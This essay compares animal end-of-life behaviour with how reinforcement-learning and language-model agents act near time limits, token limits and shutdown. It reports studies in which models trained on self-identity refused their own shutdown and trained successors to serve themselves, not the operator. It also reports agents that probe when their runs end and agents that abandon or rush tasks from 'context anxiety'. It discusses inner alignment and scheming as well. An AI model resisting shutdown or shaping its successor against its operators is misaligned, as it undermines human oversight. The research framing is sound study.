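A second task is closer to the animal models because haste can end the run. A car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and the only reward is for reaching the exit. At each step, waiting has a 50% chance of moving the car up one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% risk of a crash. Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one step left, it should overtake, because overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%. With two steps left, it should wait, because waiting first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking straight away. Pardo and colleagues found that agents given the time remaining learned to adapt to it, while agents without it settled on various fixed mixtures of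 caution and risk.

In the best-known result from this work, agents learned to lunge just before a time limit. They controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose reward depends largely on how far forward it gets. In runs of 300 steps, agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to throw themselves forward at the end, gaining a little distance but ending in a position from which they would have fallen had the simulation continued. Agents without that input did not learn to do this. The lunge meets the stricter standard that Gulyas and Powell set for animals better than hurrying would, because it gives up everything a longer run would have brought. Pardo and colleagues show the lunge only in Hopper. Agents performed better with the time input in many of the 19 control tasks they tested, but that improvement is not evidence that simulated walkers in general lunge.

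If an agent can't tell how much time is left, the run seems to end at random, whatever state the agent is in. The agent learns one average value for each situation, even though the same situation is worth a lot early in the run and almost nothing late. It is roughly like an animal whose risk of death is constant, and has no reason to change its behaviour near the end.

An agent does not always need an explicit countdown to tell that a deadline is near. If every run has the same length, it only needs the elapsed time, which it may infer from the distance it has covered. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) examined robot policies with a memory, trained to imitate demonstrations of repetitive tasks. In two of the tasks, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions correctly 89% and 80% of the time, and the policies had learned to rely on it. After an idle period,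 they overestimated their progress. An agent that used elapsed time to decide when to make its final effort could likewise make it too early after a delay.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, went further by supplying a false cue. They trained a policy for a four-legged robot to reach a target within a given time, with the time remaining as one of its inputs. After training, they kept the target always three metres ahead and fed the policy a constant value for the time left. The robot walked slowly and safely when this value was large, and faster as they reduced it. No deadline was approaching, so the number alone must have changed the gait, much as an injection of dead bacteria can change the behaviour of a healthy bird. However, walking faster does not in itself sacrifice the future, because a robot with less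 time has to walk faster to arrive at all.

The same work offers a better parallel to the Hopper lunge. When the robot was rewarded for being at the target over too short a period at the end of a run, policies learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would have crashed a real robot. Rudin and colleagues prevented this by rewarding the robot over the last second of a six-second run. That was long enough for a fall to have consequences before the run ended, so the robot had to stop in a stable position.

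Robots that are given the time remaining have since become more capable, but the newer work is less informative about terminal investment. In *Spatiotemporal Agility*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged robot the predicted landing point of a thrown ball and the time until it landed. The robot caught more balls than one that followed speed commands. Because the two received different kinds of command as well as different information about time, the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the deadline.

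### When behaviour affects the ending

A time limit is a fixed ending. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an avoidable one, such as a passenger who may stop a self-driving car after too many uncomfortable manoeuvres. Each action adds a cost to a running total C that the agent cannot see. The chance of termination, ρ(C), rises with the total along an S-shaped curve, and the agent must learn from the terminations which actions bring them on. Good behaviour can carry a negative cost, which makes up for earlier mistakes. The Bellman equation becomes, in outline,

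value now = reward now + (1 − ρ(C)) × value later

A chance of continuing that depends on what the agent does, 1 − ρ(C), replaces the fixed discount factor. It fills the role of S(e), the part of the animal model that was missing. The argument for restraint also applies, because an action that earns reward now but annoys the passenger puts all later reward at risk. An agent with a long run ahead should therefore often avoid it.

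Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game that rewards overtaking, where a simulated passenger disliked the car picking up coins. Agents that estimated the hidden costs and adjusted their discounting to match scored 8.7 on average, compared with 5.3 for agents that ignored the risk of termination. Agents that estimated the costs but didn't adjust their discounting scored 6.9. In a second version, the terminations came from a model of five people's judgements about when a ride had become continually uncomfortable, and the corresponding scores were 8.3, 4.9 and 5.9. Agents that took termination into account collected more reward because they lasted longer. Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that avoiding termination and maximising reward are the same goal here.

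Because the curve is S-shaped, an extra unit of cost matters less when the agent's chance of continuing is already low. The paper mentions this only as a difficulty for estimating costs. One more unit lowers a 50% chance to 27%, but it lowers a chance of about 5% by only three percentage points. An agent that is almost certain to be stopped therefore has little left to lose by annoying the passenger further, so it should give up its restraint. The ill animal in the earlier example switched to all-out breeding for the same reason, since its chance of survival could hardly get worse.

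A deadline should also make an agent less restrained. The passenger's patience is a reserve that has no value to the agent after the last step, so an agent that knew the ride was about to end should take the manoeuvres it had been avoiding. The driving experiments could not show this, because the agents used the same policy at every step and did not see the time remaining.

Learning is also more complicated when an agent can avoid the ending. Ribera Borrell and colleagues show that when the length of a run depends on the policy, standard formulas for improving the policy are incorrect unless they take the expected length into account. In most of their experiments, the corrected formulas learned faster. The correction affects how quickly an agent reaches the best policy but doesn't change which policy is best.

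### What the prediction requires

A trained agent should show something like terminal investment if, and only if, effort now reduces later reward, the agent can observe that the end is near, and its training included such endings and rewarded the right response to them.

If effort now has no later downside, an agent has no reason to save any for the end. A late burst can still occur for other reasons. Rudin and colleagues found that their robots tended to stand still and then sprint for the target at the last moment. Walking incurred penalties, and the discount factor made later penalties count for less, so the robots learned to delay walking. The researchers added a penalty for stalling to stop this. In a record of speed against time, such a delayed sprint would look just like a terminal surge, although the robot had not been saving anything.

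Training matters because an algorithm can be set to disregard the endings that the agent goes through. Pardo and colleagues did this by having it count, at each time limit, the reward that the agent could have expected if the run had continued, so that reaching the limit did not make the future worthless. Hopper agents trained this way on runs of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million.

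Showing an agent the limit may also leave its behaviour unchanged. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that learns new tasks over several attempts and receives the number of attempts as an input. With eight attempts, AdA might have done better overall by exploring on the first and accepting a lower score there. Yet it scored the same on its first attempt whether it had eight attempts or one. Either exploring more would not have helped in these tasks, or the training had discouraged it by rewarding every attempt and discounting the later ones. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it does not count against the theory. But anyone testing for a response to a deadline must first establish that the training would have rewarded one.

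## The case that the comparison breaks down

The Bellman equation describes what the best policy would do near an end. A real agent may follow a different policy, and its reward, effort and ending may be too unlike an animal's for us to learn much from the shared mathematics.

### What outlasts the end

The chicks of a bird that works itself to death still count towards its fitness, but nothing an agent leaves behind adds to its reward once the episode ends. The formula B(e) + S(e)V doesn't show this difference, because it credits a parent with its young as soon as it raises them. The difference appears in where the last effort goes. The chilled nematodes moved fat into eggs that would hatch later, while the Hopper robot threw itself forward to gain a little distance. A dying parent should neglect its own body but still invest in what will outlast it, whereas an agent that collects reward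 only until the end should neglect anything useful only after that, including notes for whoever takes over its work.

The best reply is that a trained agent may be pursuing something other than its reward. Training selects policies that score well, and a policy that makes plans may be pursuing a goal that only correlated with a high score during training. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), call the task of matching the policy's goal to the training objective the inner alignment problem. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of humans, who pursue pleasure, love and curiosity even though evolution favoured people who left more offspring. A coding agent whose goal was a program that still works next month would value the future even at its last step.

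An agent's late surge could disappear if the agent values what it leaves behind. The earlier agent with a stock to divide spent everything on its last step. If it also values the logarithm of whatever it leaves, with weight w, the best share to spend on that step is 1/(1 + w). That share is half the stock if w is 1. If w is 9, it is 10%, the same share the agent would spend with no deadline and a discount factor of 0.9.

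In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five language models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. In different versions, "I" meant the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the process now running, the model's family of past and future versions, its goal, or its preferences. In one hypothetical scenario, the model had built a more capable successor and was about to retire. The original models set up the successor to follow the human operator in 96% of answers. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41% to 46% of answers. They chose to train the successor as their own continuation about as often.

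These versions resemble a parent more than Hopper does. However, choosing a continuation used no resources that the models could have put to other uses, so the experiment did not test whether they would give anything up for it.

The reply makes the comparison harder to test. A late rush for points fits an agent that pursues its reward, and careful handover notes fit an agent whose goal extends beyond the run. Researchers need evidence of the agent's goal before they run the test. Otherwise they could count either result as support for the comparison.

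### Endings that training never included

Animals have undergone selection under cold, infection and old age for many generations. A language model told that it will shut down in ten minutes may have had no training on such an ending. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a learned policy only has to perform well on the training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* mentions a program that learned to classify white animals as dogs, a rule that worked on its training pictures. An agent's response to an unfamiliar ending could rest on an equally accidental rule.

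Animals also meet unfamiliar dangers, and may respond to them through familiar cues. For example, Tasmanian devils now breed earlier, and if extra food explains this, they are responding to an old cue that a new disease happened to change. Similarly, an agent could respond sensibly to a new kind of ending if it resembled one from training.

The closest match would be a limit on steps or tokens that affected the agent's reward in training. An agent that had learned to use up its reserves as such a limit approached might do the same when it read about a shutdown. It might also generalise from stories and advice about deadlines, and act as the people or fictional machines in them do. Tannira and Bettencourt leave open how learning agents estimate hazards, and how mistakes in those estimates affect the agents' behaviour.

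Hao and Ho's experiment shows that training on text alone can change how a model responds to an ending. They removed every preference, intention and value judgement from the training dialogues and used no reward. The models still became more likely to refuse a proposal to end whatever they had learned to identify with. So when an agent responds to an ending that its training never included, the response is weak evidence that the agent learned it by maximising reward.

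*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) rejects a common version of this parallel, in which evolution trained humans in the ancestral world and then deployed them in the modern one. People keep learning all their lives, so Pope regards a modern human as a new training run on different data. A model whose weights stay fixed after training cannot adjust this way. Lifelong learning helps animals less with death itself, because they cannot learn from having died and must either learn from lesser dangers or inherit a response.

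### Effort without a later cost

A bird that overworks ends the season in worse condition. A program's weights are the same after a demanding run as after an idle one. If effort has no effect on the future, S′(e) is zero, and the condition for the best effort, B′(e) = −S′(e)V, becomes

B′(e) = 0

The agent's best action no longer depends on V. The agent should do whatever adds reward at every step, however many steps remain, so it has no restraint to abandon at the end.

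Proponents of the comparison can answer that software agents can also use up a token allowance, break code they will need later, or lose the patience of a user who can stop them. But these losses usually stay within one run, and the next begins with a fresh allowance. The whole run therefore corresponds to an animal's life, and a single step corresponds to a breeding season. To show terminal investment in an agent, a researcher has to identify the resource it was holding in reserve and show that using it early would have reduced later reward.

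Even with a reserve, effort need not rise gradually. In one of Tannira and Bettencourt's examples, whatever the agent doesn't spend grows by a factor A at each step. If reward is proportional to the amount spent and there is no deadline, the agent should spend everything at once when γA is below 1, where γ is the discount factor, and never spend anything when γA is above 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. If the stock grows by 5% a step, γA is 0.945, so the agent spends everything immediately and a later deadline makes no difference. If it grows by 20%, γA is 1.08, so the agent waits and spends everything on the last step before the deadline. Many software tasks have a single pass-or-fail score, which also favours a sudden change over a gradual one.

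An agent's behaviour may also change near a deadline for unrelated reasons. For example, it may stop testing its code because it has already found most of the bugs. Tannira and Bettencourt show that slower growth in a reward has the same effect on behaviour as heavier discounting, and they recommend that experiments vary the two separately. For a coding agent, that would mean giving it the same half-finished program each time and changing only the number of steps left.

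### Which end counts

Unlike an animal, which dies once, an agent can end in several ways. Its context window can fill up, though some systems then continue from a summary. It can finish its task, or a user can close the session while the same weights keep running in thousands of other sessions.

A company can also retire the model, but the weights may survive. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, according to a passage that Häggström quotes in *On model weight preservation*. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and that it was the first model to go through the full retirement process. The process includes an interview with the model about its retirement. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Commitments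 on model deprecation and preservation*, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about retiring were generally neutral, though they included a request for more support for users attached to particular models.

Biology suggests a way to choose between these endings. For a snail castrated by a parasite, the ending that matters is the end of its breeding life. The equivalent for an agent is the point after which nothing it does can add to its reward, whatever happens to its weights. For Hopper, that point was the time limit.

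A language model's response to an ending may depend on how it describes itself. Hao and Ho asked each version whether it would approve a proposal to end the thing it identified with. In a separate scenario, they proposed shutting down the current model, deleting its weights and giving its work to either an identical copy or an unrelated model.

| What the model had learned "I" refers to | Rise in refusals to end that thing (percentage points) | Approved an identical substitute | Approved an unrelated substitute |
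|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | – | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 45 | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | 52 | 11% | 5% |
| Its model family | 27 | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 8 | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 24 | 84% | 13% |

The version that identified with its weights usually accepted deletion if the same weights survived elsewhere. The version that identified with the running process usually refused, because that process would end either way. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model will take a shutdown notice to mean it has no future. They need to specify what will happen to the work, the files and any copies, and vary each separately.

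The percentages may not apply to agents doing real tasks, because they come from hypothetical multiple-choice questions. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

### Haste learned from people

Language models learned from human writing, which is full of people hurrying to meet deadlines. A model that hurries may simply be continuing a familiar kind of text.

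*Why Do People Increase Effort Near a Deadline?* (Emanuel, Katzir and Liberman, 2022) reports four laboratory experiments with 311 people in total. The researchers measured effort by how fast people pressed keys in a computer game. Effort rose more steeply as people approached a deadline than as they approached a target level of performance. It also rose more steeply when people had a second task at the same time, and when each action in the game achieved more. Key-press speed does not show whether people also became less accurate.

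Emanuel and colleagues explain the rise by opportunity cost, the value of what else a person could be doing. As the deadline approaches, people lose little by putting off other activities until afterwards, but find it harder to make up time lost from the main task. This explanation depends on people having time left after the deadline, so the human rush is a poor example of terminal investment. A model that copied it perfectly would be copying behaviour suited to a different problem from the one facing an animal near death.

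*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes an agent that wrote about urgency when it had no task to hurry. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run, and told them they could do what they wanted. One agent asked the operator about their interaction as if it were a game, and the operator replied that it could not be infinite, "since I'm mortal". The agent then wrote that this added "urgency and poignancy", because it could not recover wasted cycles. No agent in the 18 runs tried to continue beyond its session. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for the agents' reflections on themselves.

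A model can write about haste without working any differently. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that a system doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Researchers should therefore look at how an agent uses its steps and give little weight to how it describes its situation.

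Imitation and optimisation can also both shape how an agent behaves near a deadline. People often handle deadlines sensibly, so a model that copies them may come close to the best policy, and later training can strengthen the behaviours that earn reward. To separate the two influences, researchers need tasks in which the human habit differs from the best policy.

One such test would vary what follows the deadline. An agent could have ten steps left on a task, after which it either stops for good or starts a second task with the same files and whatever remains of its allowance. An optimiser should use up its allowance only if it is about to stop for good, whereas an agent copying human haste might use it up either way. The human study suggests another version, in which two tasks earn equal reward per step and expire together. People put off competing activities until after a deadline, but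 here neither task can wait, so an optimiser has no reason to drop one.

Researchers could test for imitation with tasks in which haste is a mistake. The car in the queue, with two steps left and one place to go, does better to wait before it tries to overtake. If a language model in an equivalent task overtook at once because time was short, imitation would seem more likely. Researchers could also replace the countdown with an arbitrary symbol whose meaning the model can learn only from its rewards. A correct response to that symbol could hardly come from human stories about deadlines. Finally, they could test the same model before and after training on reward. If it was already hasty before the training and did not change, that would point to imitation.

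These tests would still leave a third possibility. A capable model may work out the best plan from the rules and follow it, without having learned a response to endings from reward or copied one from people. It would then be optimising by reasoning about the rules, which sparrows don't do.

### A shared optimum and a shared mechanism

Two processes can produce the same best behaviour in different ways, and they behave differently when conditions change. The mathematics they share does not predict that dead bacteria will mislead a healthy bird, or that an idle period will mislead a robot that relies on elapsed time.

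Pope gives a general reason for caution about such comparisons while criticising a different one, which predicts that AI abilities will leap ahead as human abilities did. Pope argues that a human brain makes more than a billion learning updates in a generation, and that nearly all of this learning was lost at death until culture began to pass some of it on. AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, so Pope concludes that the human leap is not evidence about AI. Pope compares it to a carmaker whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, from which other carmakers can learn nothing about their own cars.

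In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from similar cases. Pope replies that two situations can look alike on the surface and have entirely different causes. Terminal investment meets Pope's standard better than the leap in abilities does, because its central cause, a fall in what the future is worth, can exist in both animals and agents, and researchers can check whether it does. Pope's argument still rules out applying the details of animal behaviour to agents, such as the level of threat at which an agent should switch.

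Yudkowsky and Soares often argue from evolution, but they also describe its limits as a guide to AI. Natural selection has to build a whole brain from a genome that holds about 750 megabytes, so it strongly favours simple, general solutions. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every weight directly and can store far more separate patterns. An animal may therefore have one broad response to feeling ill, while a language model may have many unrelated habits, such as hurrying in coding tasks but not in conversation. Results from one kind of task would then be weak evidence about another. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the related point that selection acts on genomes, which build brains that learn values, and that the analogy would be closer if selection acted on brains directly.

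Critics also disagree about what kind of selection AI undergoes. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems vary, succeed to different degrees and pass on their features, so natural selection will make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), reply that AI development is closer to domestication, because people with foresight choose which systems to keep and can favour docile ones. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* takes a similar view of training. If they are right, wild animals may be the wrong comparison. The meta-analysis by Foo and colleagues deliberately excluded domesticated animals.

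Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), take evolution more seriously as a guide. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that even breeders may lose control, because they are selecting AI for intelligence and this could make it harder to manage.

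Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), answers that a deployed model has no stake in its own propagation. A moth leaves more descendants if its deception works, but a deployed model's deception has no effect on its future copies. By the same reasoning, a deployed model's final effort would not make such efforts more common in later models unless developers trained them on the results. But the effort could still be a habit from training, as with Hopper, which also had no stake in being copied and learned to lunge because lunging raised its score.

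The comparison with breeding is therefore most useful for explaining where such habits come from. Developers decide when scoring stops and what counts towards the score, so they can cause a late surge by accident. They can also remove it, as Rudin and colleagues did with their robot's last-moment jumps.

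## Language-model agents that are short of time or tokens

Hopper could learn to lunge because one of its inputs was the time remaining. A language model has no internal clock. It has to infer how much time has passed from the text in its context, such as timestamps in a log, and its estimate of how many tokens it has used is often just as indirect. An agent that misjudges how much time or how many tokens it has left could rush when it has plenty, or work at its usual pace until someone cuts it off.

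### Judging time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to automated research. Each agent was a model running in a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex. The researchers ran each agent on each task three times, asking it to work for a different length of time in each run. The requested times ranged from one minute to 60 hours, and the longest for a given task was typically 16 times the shortest. Agents could look up the time, and nothing stopped them when the requested time was over.

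| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of the length requested. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest ones. These early stops are poor evidence of haste, because Fable had probably finished the task. On open-ended work, such as optimising a program, it followed the requested length much more closely.

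Agents that stopped on time did not always work until the end. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 tool-use runs in which Astra stopped on time. In 11 of them, Astra was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24 it rechecked earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. The longest requested time produced a better score than the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks.

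To find out where the agents' sense of time came from, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them how long 23 finished runs had taken. When Sol could see the whole session, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps, other clues about time and the model's hidden reasoning, the factor rose to 5.4. For Fable and Astra it rose to about 2.6. The errors were largest on short exam questions, and excluding those, the three factors were between 1.4 and 2.0. Agents evidently judge time from clues in their surroundings, so a false timestamp might mislead them, although the experiment did not test this.

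Agents also tended to overestimate how long tasks would take. Sol's forecasts were too high for 83% of tasks, Astra's for 66% and Fable's for 63%. An agent with this bias could conclude it was short of time when it had enough.

Some agents may try to find out when their runs will end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that apparently came from OpenAI's internal runs and used an external "heartbeat" signal to probe for this. Finding out when a run ends is not in itself the kind of response that life history theory predicts.

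### Deadlines in a negotiation

Agents in AgentTime were asked to fill a period of time, whereas those in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) faced a limit that cut them off. Pairs of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job contract, with terms such as salary, holidays and start date. Each message used up the time it would take to speak it at 150 words a minute, and both agents knew this rule.

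Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also included the number of seconds left. The offers were almost equally generous in both conditions, but the odds of an agent accepting a given offer were six times higher with the countdown.

The same model closed between 98% and 100% of deals when the limit was a number of turns, from five to nine, instead of a time. The agents with only one notice of the time limit exchanged 6.7 messages on average, more than the five that were enough under a turn limit. They had room to reach a deal and did not use it. A turn limit is easier to follow because an agent can count the messages in front of it, whereas seconds depend on how long each message was. (It also removes the need to keep messages short, so the two tests differ in more than the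 unit of measurement.)

An agent that accepts a late offer it would have refused earlier in the negotiation resembles the parasitoid wasp that became less selective as the air pressure fell. Neither has to work harder or sacrifice anything it could have used later, so the negotiations are evidence of sensitivity to a deadline but not of terminal investment.

Language-model agents under a deadline do not always respond to the time remaining. In another version of the experiment, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with the same sentence at every turn, reminding agents that the deadline was approaching and telling them to act with urgency. Agents closed more deals with this sentence than with the countdown. Because the sentence never changed, agents that responded to it were following an instruction, not tracking how much time remained.

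The countdown's effect is harder to dismiss this way. In tests in May 2026, the researchers repeated the original time limit every turn without saying how much time was left. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 7% of deals with this reminder, compared with 2% without it and 23% with the countdown. Most of the improvement therefore depended on updating the time remaining. In a separate batch, the researchers told agents to work out the remaining time before each move.

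| Model | Limit stated once | Agent told to track the time | Remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Telling agents to keep track of time helped two models but not the third, so whether an agent can work out how much time it has left depends heavily on the model. In the main experiment, the countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of ten model configurations. Four of the ten never closed a deal without the countdown, and researchers can't measure how an agent responds to time if it can hardly negotiate at all.

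### Effort, haste and giving up

An agent that thinks it is running out of time or tokens can do at least three things. It can work harder, using up its reserves to get a better result now. It can rush, doing less on the current task so that it has something to hand in. Or it can give up and leave the task undone, perhaps with most of its allowance unused.

Working harder is the only response that clearly matches terminal investment. Haste is ambiguous because an agent near its limit is right to skip tests that could only help it later, but skipping the last check on its answer with thousands of tokens left just makes its work worse. Giving up differs from reproductive restraint, though the two might look alike, because a bird that abandons its brood can breed again next year, while an agent usually gains nothing from tokens left over at the end of a run.

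The best-known observation is of a model hurrying to finish, and it comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In September 2025 Cognition began offering Devin with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marcu (2025) wrote in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* that the model behaved so differently from earlier ones that the company had to rethink Devin's design. One difference was how the model managed its own context window. In Cognition's more detailed account, quoted by Nolan (2025) in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, the model summarised its work and made quicker decisions to finish as it neared the limit of its context window. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished although it still had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave its wrong estimates very precisely.

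Cognition called this "context anxiety". The name describes a pattern of behaviour, and using it does not require the model to feel anything.

The company's remedy was close to an experiment. It switched on a version of the model with a context window of a million tokens but stopped each run at 200,000, the model's usual limit. The model then behaved as if it had more room, and the shortcuts disappeared. This reverses the immune challenge, which makes an animal's survival prospects seem worse than they are. Changing the apparent limit without changing the real one should isolate the effect of the model's estimate of how much room it has left. But Nolan reports no counts of shortcuts before and after, and the longer-context version might have differed in other ways.

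Sonnet 4.5 could respond to its context limit because Anthropic had given it information about the limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model tracks its remaining context throughout a conversation and may try to wrap up its work as the limit approaches. The documentation advises developers whose harness can save or summarise the context to tell the model so. Such an agent can continue its work past the limit, so if it wraps up early, it is wrongly treating the limit as final.

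The model also wrote more notes and summaries for itself near the limit. These are worth writing only if the run might continue from them. Cognition's observation does not show whether the model's behaviour suited a run that was about to end for good or one that might continue.

In a March 2026 post about agents that build whole applications, Anthropic describes two ways of dealing with a full context window. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. A reset starts a new agent with an empty window and a file of notes left by the old one. Sonnet 4.5 still ended its work too early even with compaction, so the developers had to use resets.

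### Abandoned puzzles

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic study of context anxiety, though it mainly measured giving up. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127 moves and 12 disks take 4,095. The method is the same at every size, so a model can be capable of solving a puzzle and still give up on writing out the answer.

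The researchers gave six models 270 puzzles each, with two to 12 disks. Other language models then searched the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. The researchers attributed a failure to context anxiety if the model had made such a statement, and to a lack of ability if it had not.

| Model | Failures attributed to context anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
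| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that led Cognition to coin the term "context anxiety", ranks second from bottom. This is compatible with Cognition's finding because the behaviours differ. Cognition saw the model rush towards the end of long coding sessions, whereas a puzzle requires a single answer, which the model can decline to write at the outset. A model can be prone to rushing but not to giving up, and a single score for context anxiety would hide this difference.

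Giving up may sometimes have been the right choice. By the paper's estimate, Claude models use about 25 tokens per move, so a 12-disk puzzle would take about 102,000 tokens, well over their limit of 64,000. Because scoring was all-or-nothing, an agent gained nothing by starting an answer it couldn't fit within the limit. Sonnet 4.5 did solve 2% of these puzzles, though, so the estimate may be too high. Puzzles with 12 disks made up about a third of Sonnet 3.7's failures. Even if it gave up on every one of those, giving up would still account for nearly 60% of its failures on smaller puzzles, whose answers would have fitted easily.

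Igbinedion and colleagues propose that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. When a model had expressed anxiety, its estimate was about 24% too high, and otherwise it was about 19% too low. But they collected these estimates after the model had answered, by showing it its own solution and asking how many tokens the final answer alone had used. An estimate made afterwards cannot have caused the model to give up, though it may reflect a bias that was already there. Abandoned answers also tend to be short, so a small error in tokens is a large percentage error. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to ask for the estimate before the model starts.

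The researchers found that, for the same model and puzzle size, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in runs where the model expressed anxiety. Part of this gap follows by definition, because a model that declines to write the answer cannot get it right. A model may also start remarking on the length because it is already struggling.

The effect on effort was inconsistent. Correct solutions to the Tower of Hanoi were 54% longer when the model had expressed anxiety, which could suggest harder work, though the researchers read it as inefficiency. In a second task, finding the shortest path across a grid, correct answers were shorter when the model had expressed anxiety. Neither task shows that extra tokens improved the result.

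The labels are also uncertain. Three people checked 50 of the reasoning transcripts and agreed with one another only moderately. The language-model judges reported anxiety in 21% of the transcripts where most of the three found none, and missed it in 20% of those where most found it.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by further training GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the reasoning behind correct solutions, leaving out any reasoning that mentioned running out of room. In one test they trained it only on puzzles with an even number of disks and checked how often it expressed anxiety on puzzles with an odd number. The rate fell from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven.

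Its success rate changed much less, rising from 77% to 83% with five disks and from 3% to 7% with seven. There were 30 puzzles of each size, so it solved two more with five disks and one more with seven. If worry about length had been the main obstacle with seven disks, halving that worry should have helped more. The choice of training examples did matter, since a model trained on all correct solutions, including anxious ones, solved only 47% of the five-disk puzzles. Both models improved on small grids, which neither had trained on, from 3% to 30% for the one trained without anxious reasoning and to 23% for the one trained with it.

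Training can therefore change how often a model describes a task as too long, which suggests that the description reflects a habit rather than a fixed limit on what the model can do.

### A game that could end after any round

A token budget is a known limit, at least in principle. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, instead tested a constant hazard, in which the game had the same chance of ending after every round. The models knew this probability, which was 10%, 25% or 75% depending on the tournament. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against simple programmed strategies. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets nothing.

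Game theorists call the value of future rounds the "shadow of the future", much as Gurven does for animals. Suppose a game continues with probability q after each round, and the opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for good. A player that always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − q) points, and one that always defects can expect 5 + q/(1 − q). The two are equal when q is one half, and always defecting earns more points when q is lower.

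| Chance of ending after each round | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

The points ignore a cap of 30 rounds, which few games reached. Gemini's behaviour changed little between the two lower hazards, then switched almost completely at the highest, as it should if the best strategy changes at 50%. GPT-4o mini did not adapt, and the tournament's selection process eliminated it.

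Retaliation cannot explain Gemini's result. It might have lowered cooperation in some tournaments, because successful strategies multiplied and so the opponents changed. But with a 75% chance of ending after each round, games last only 1.3 rounds on average, and about three moves in four are opening moves, made before the opponent has done anything. Gemini must have defected on nearly all of them. Short games also make GPT-4o mini's rise to 96% less surprising, since a trusting player cooperates more often when it is rarely provoked.

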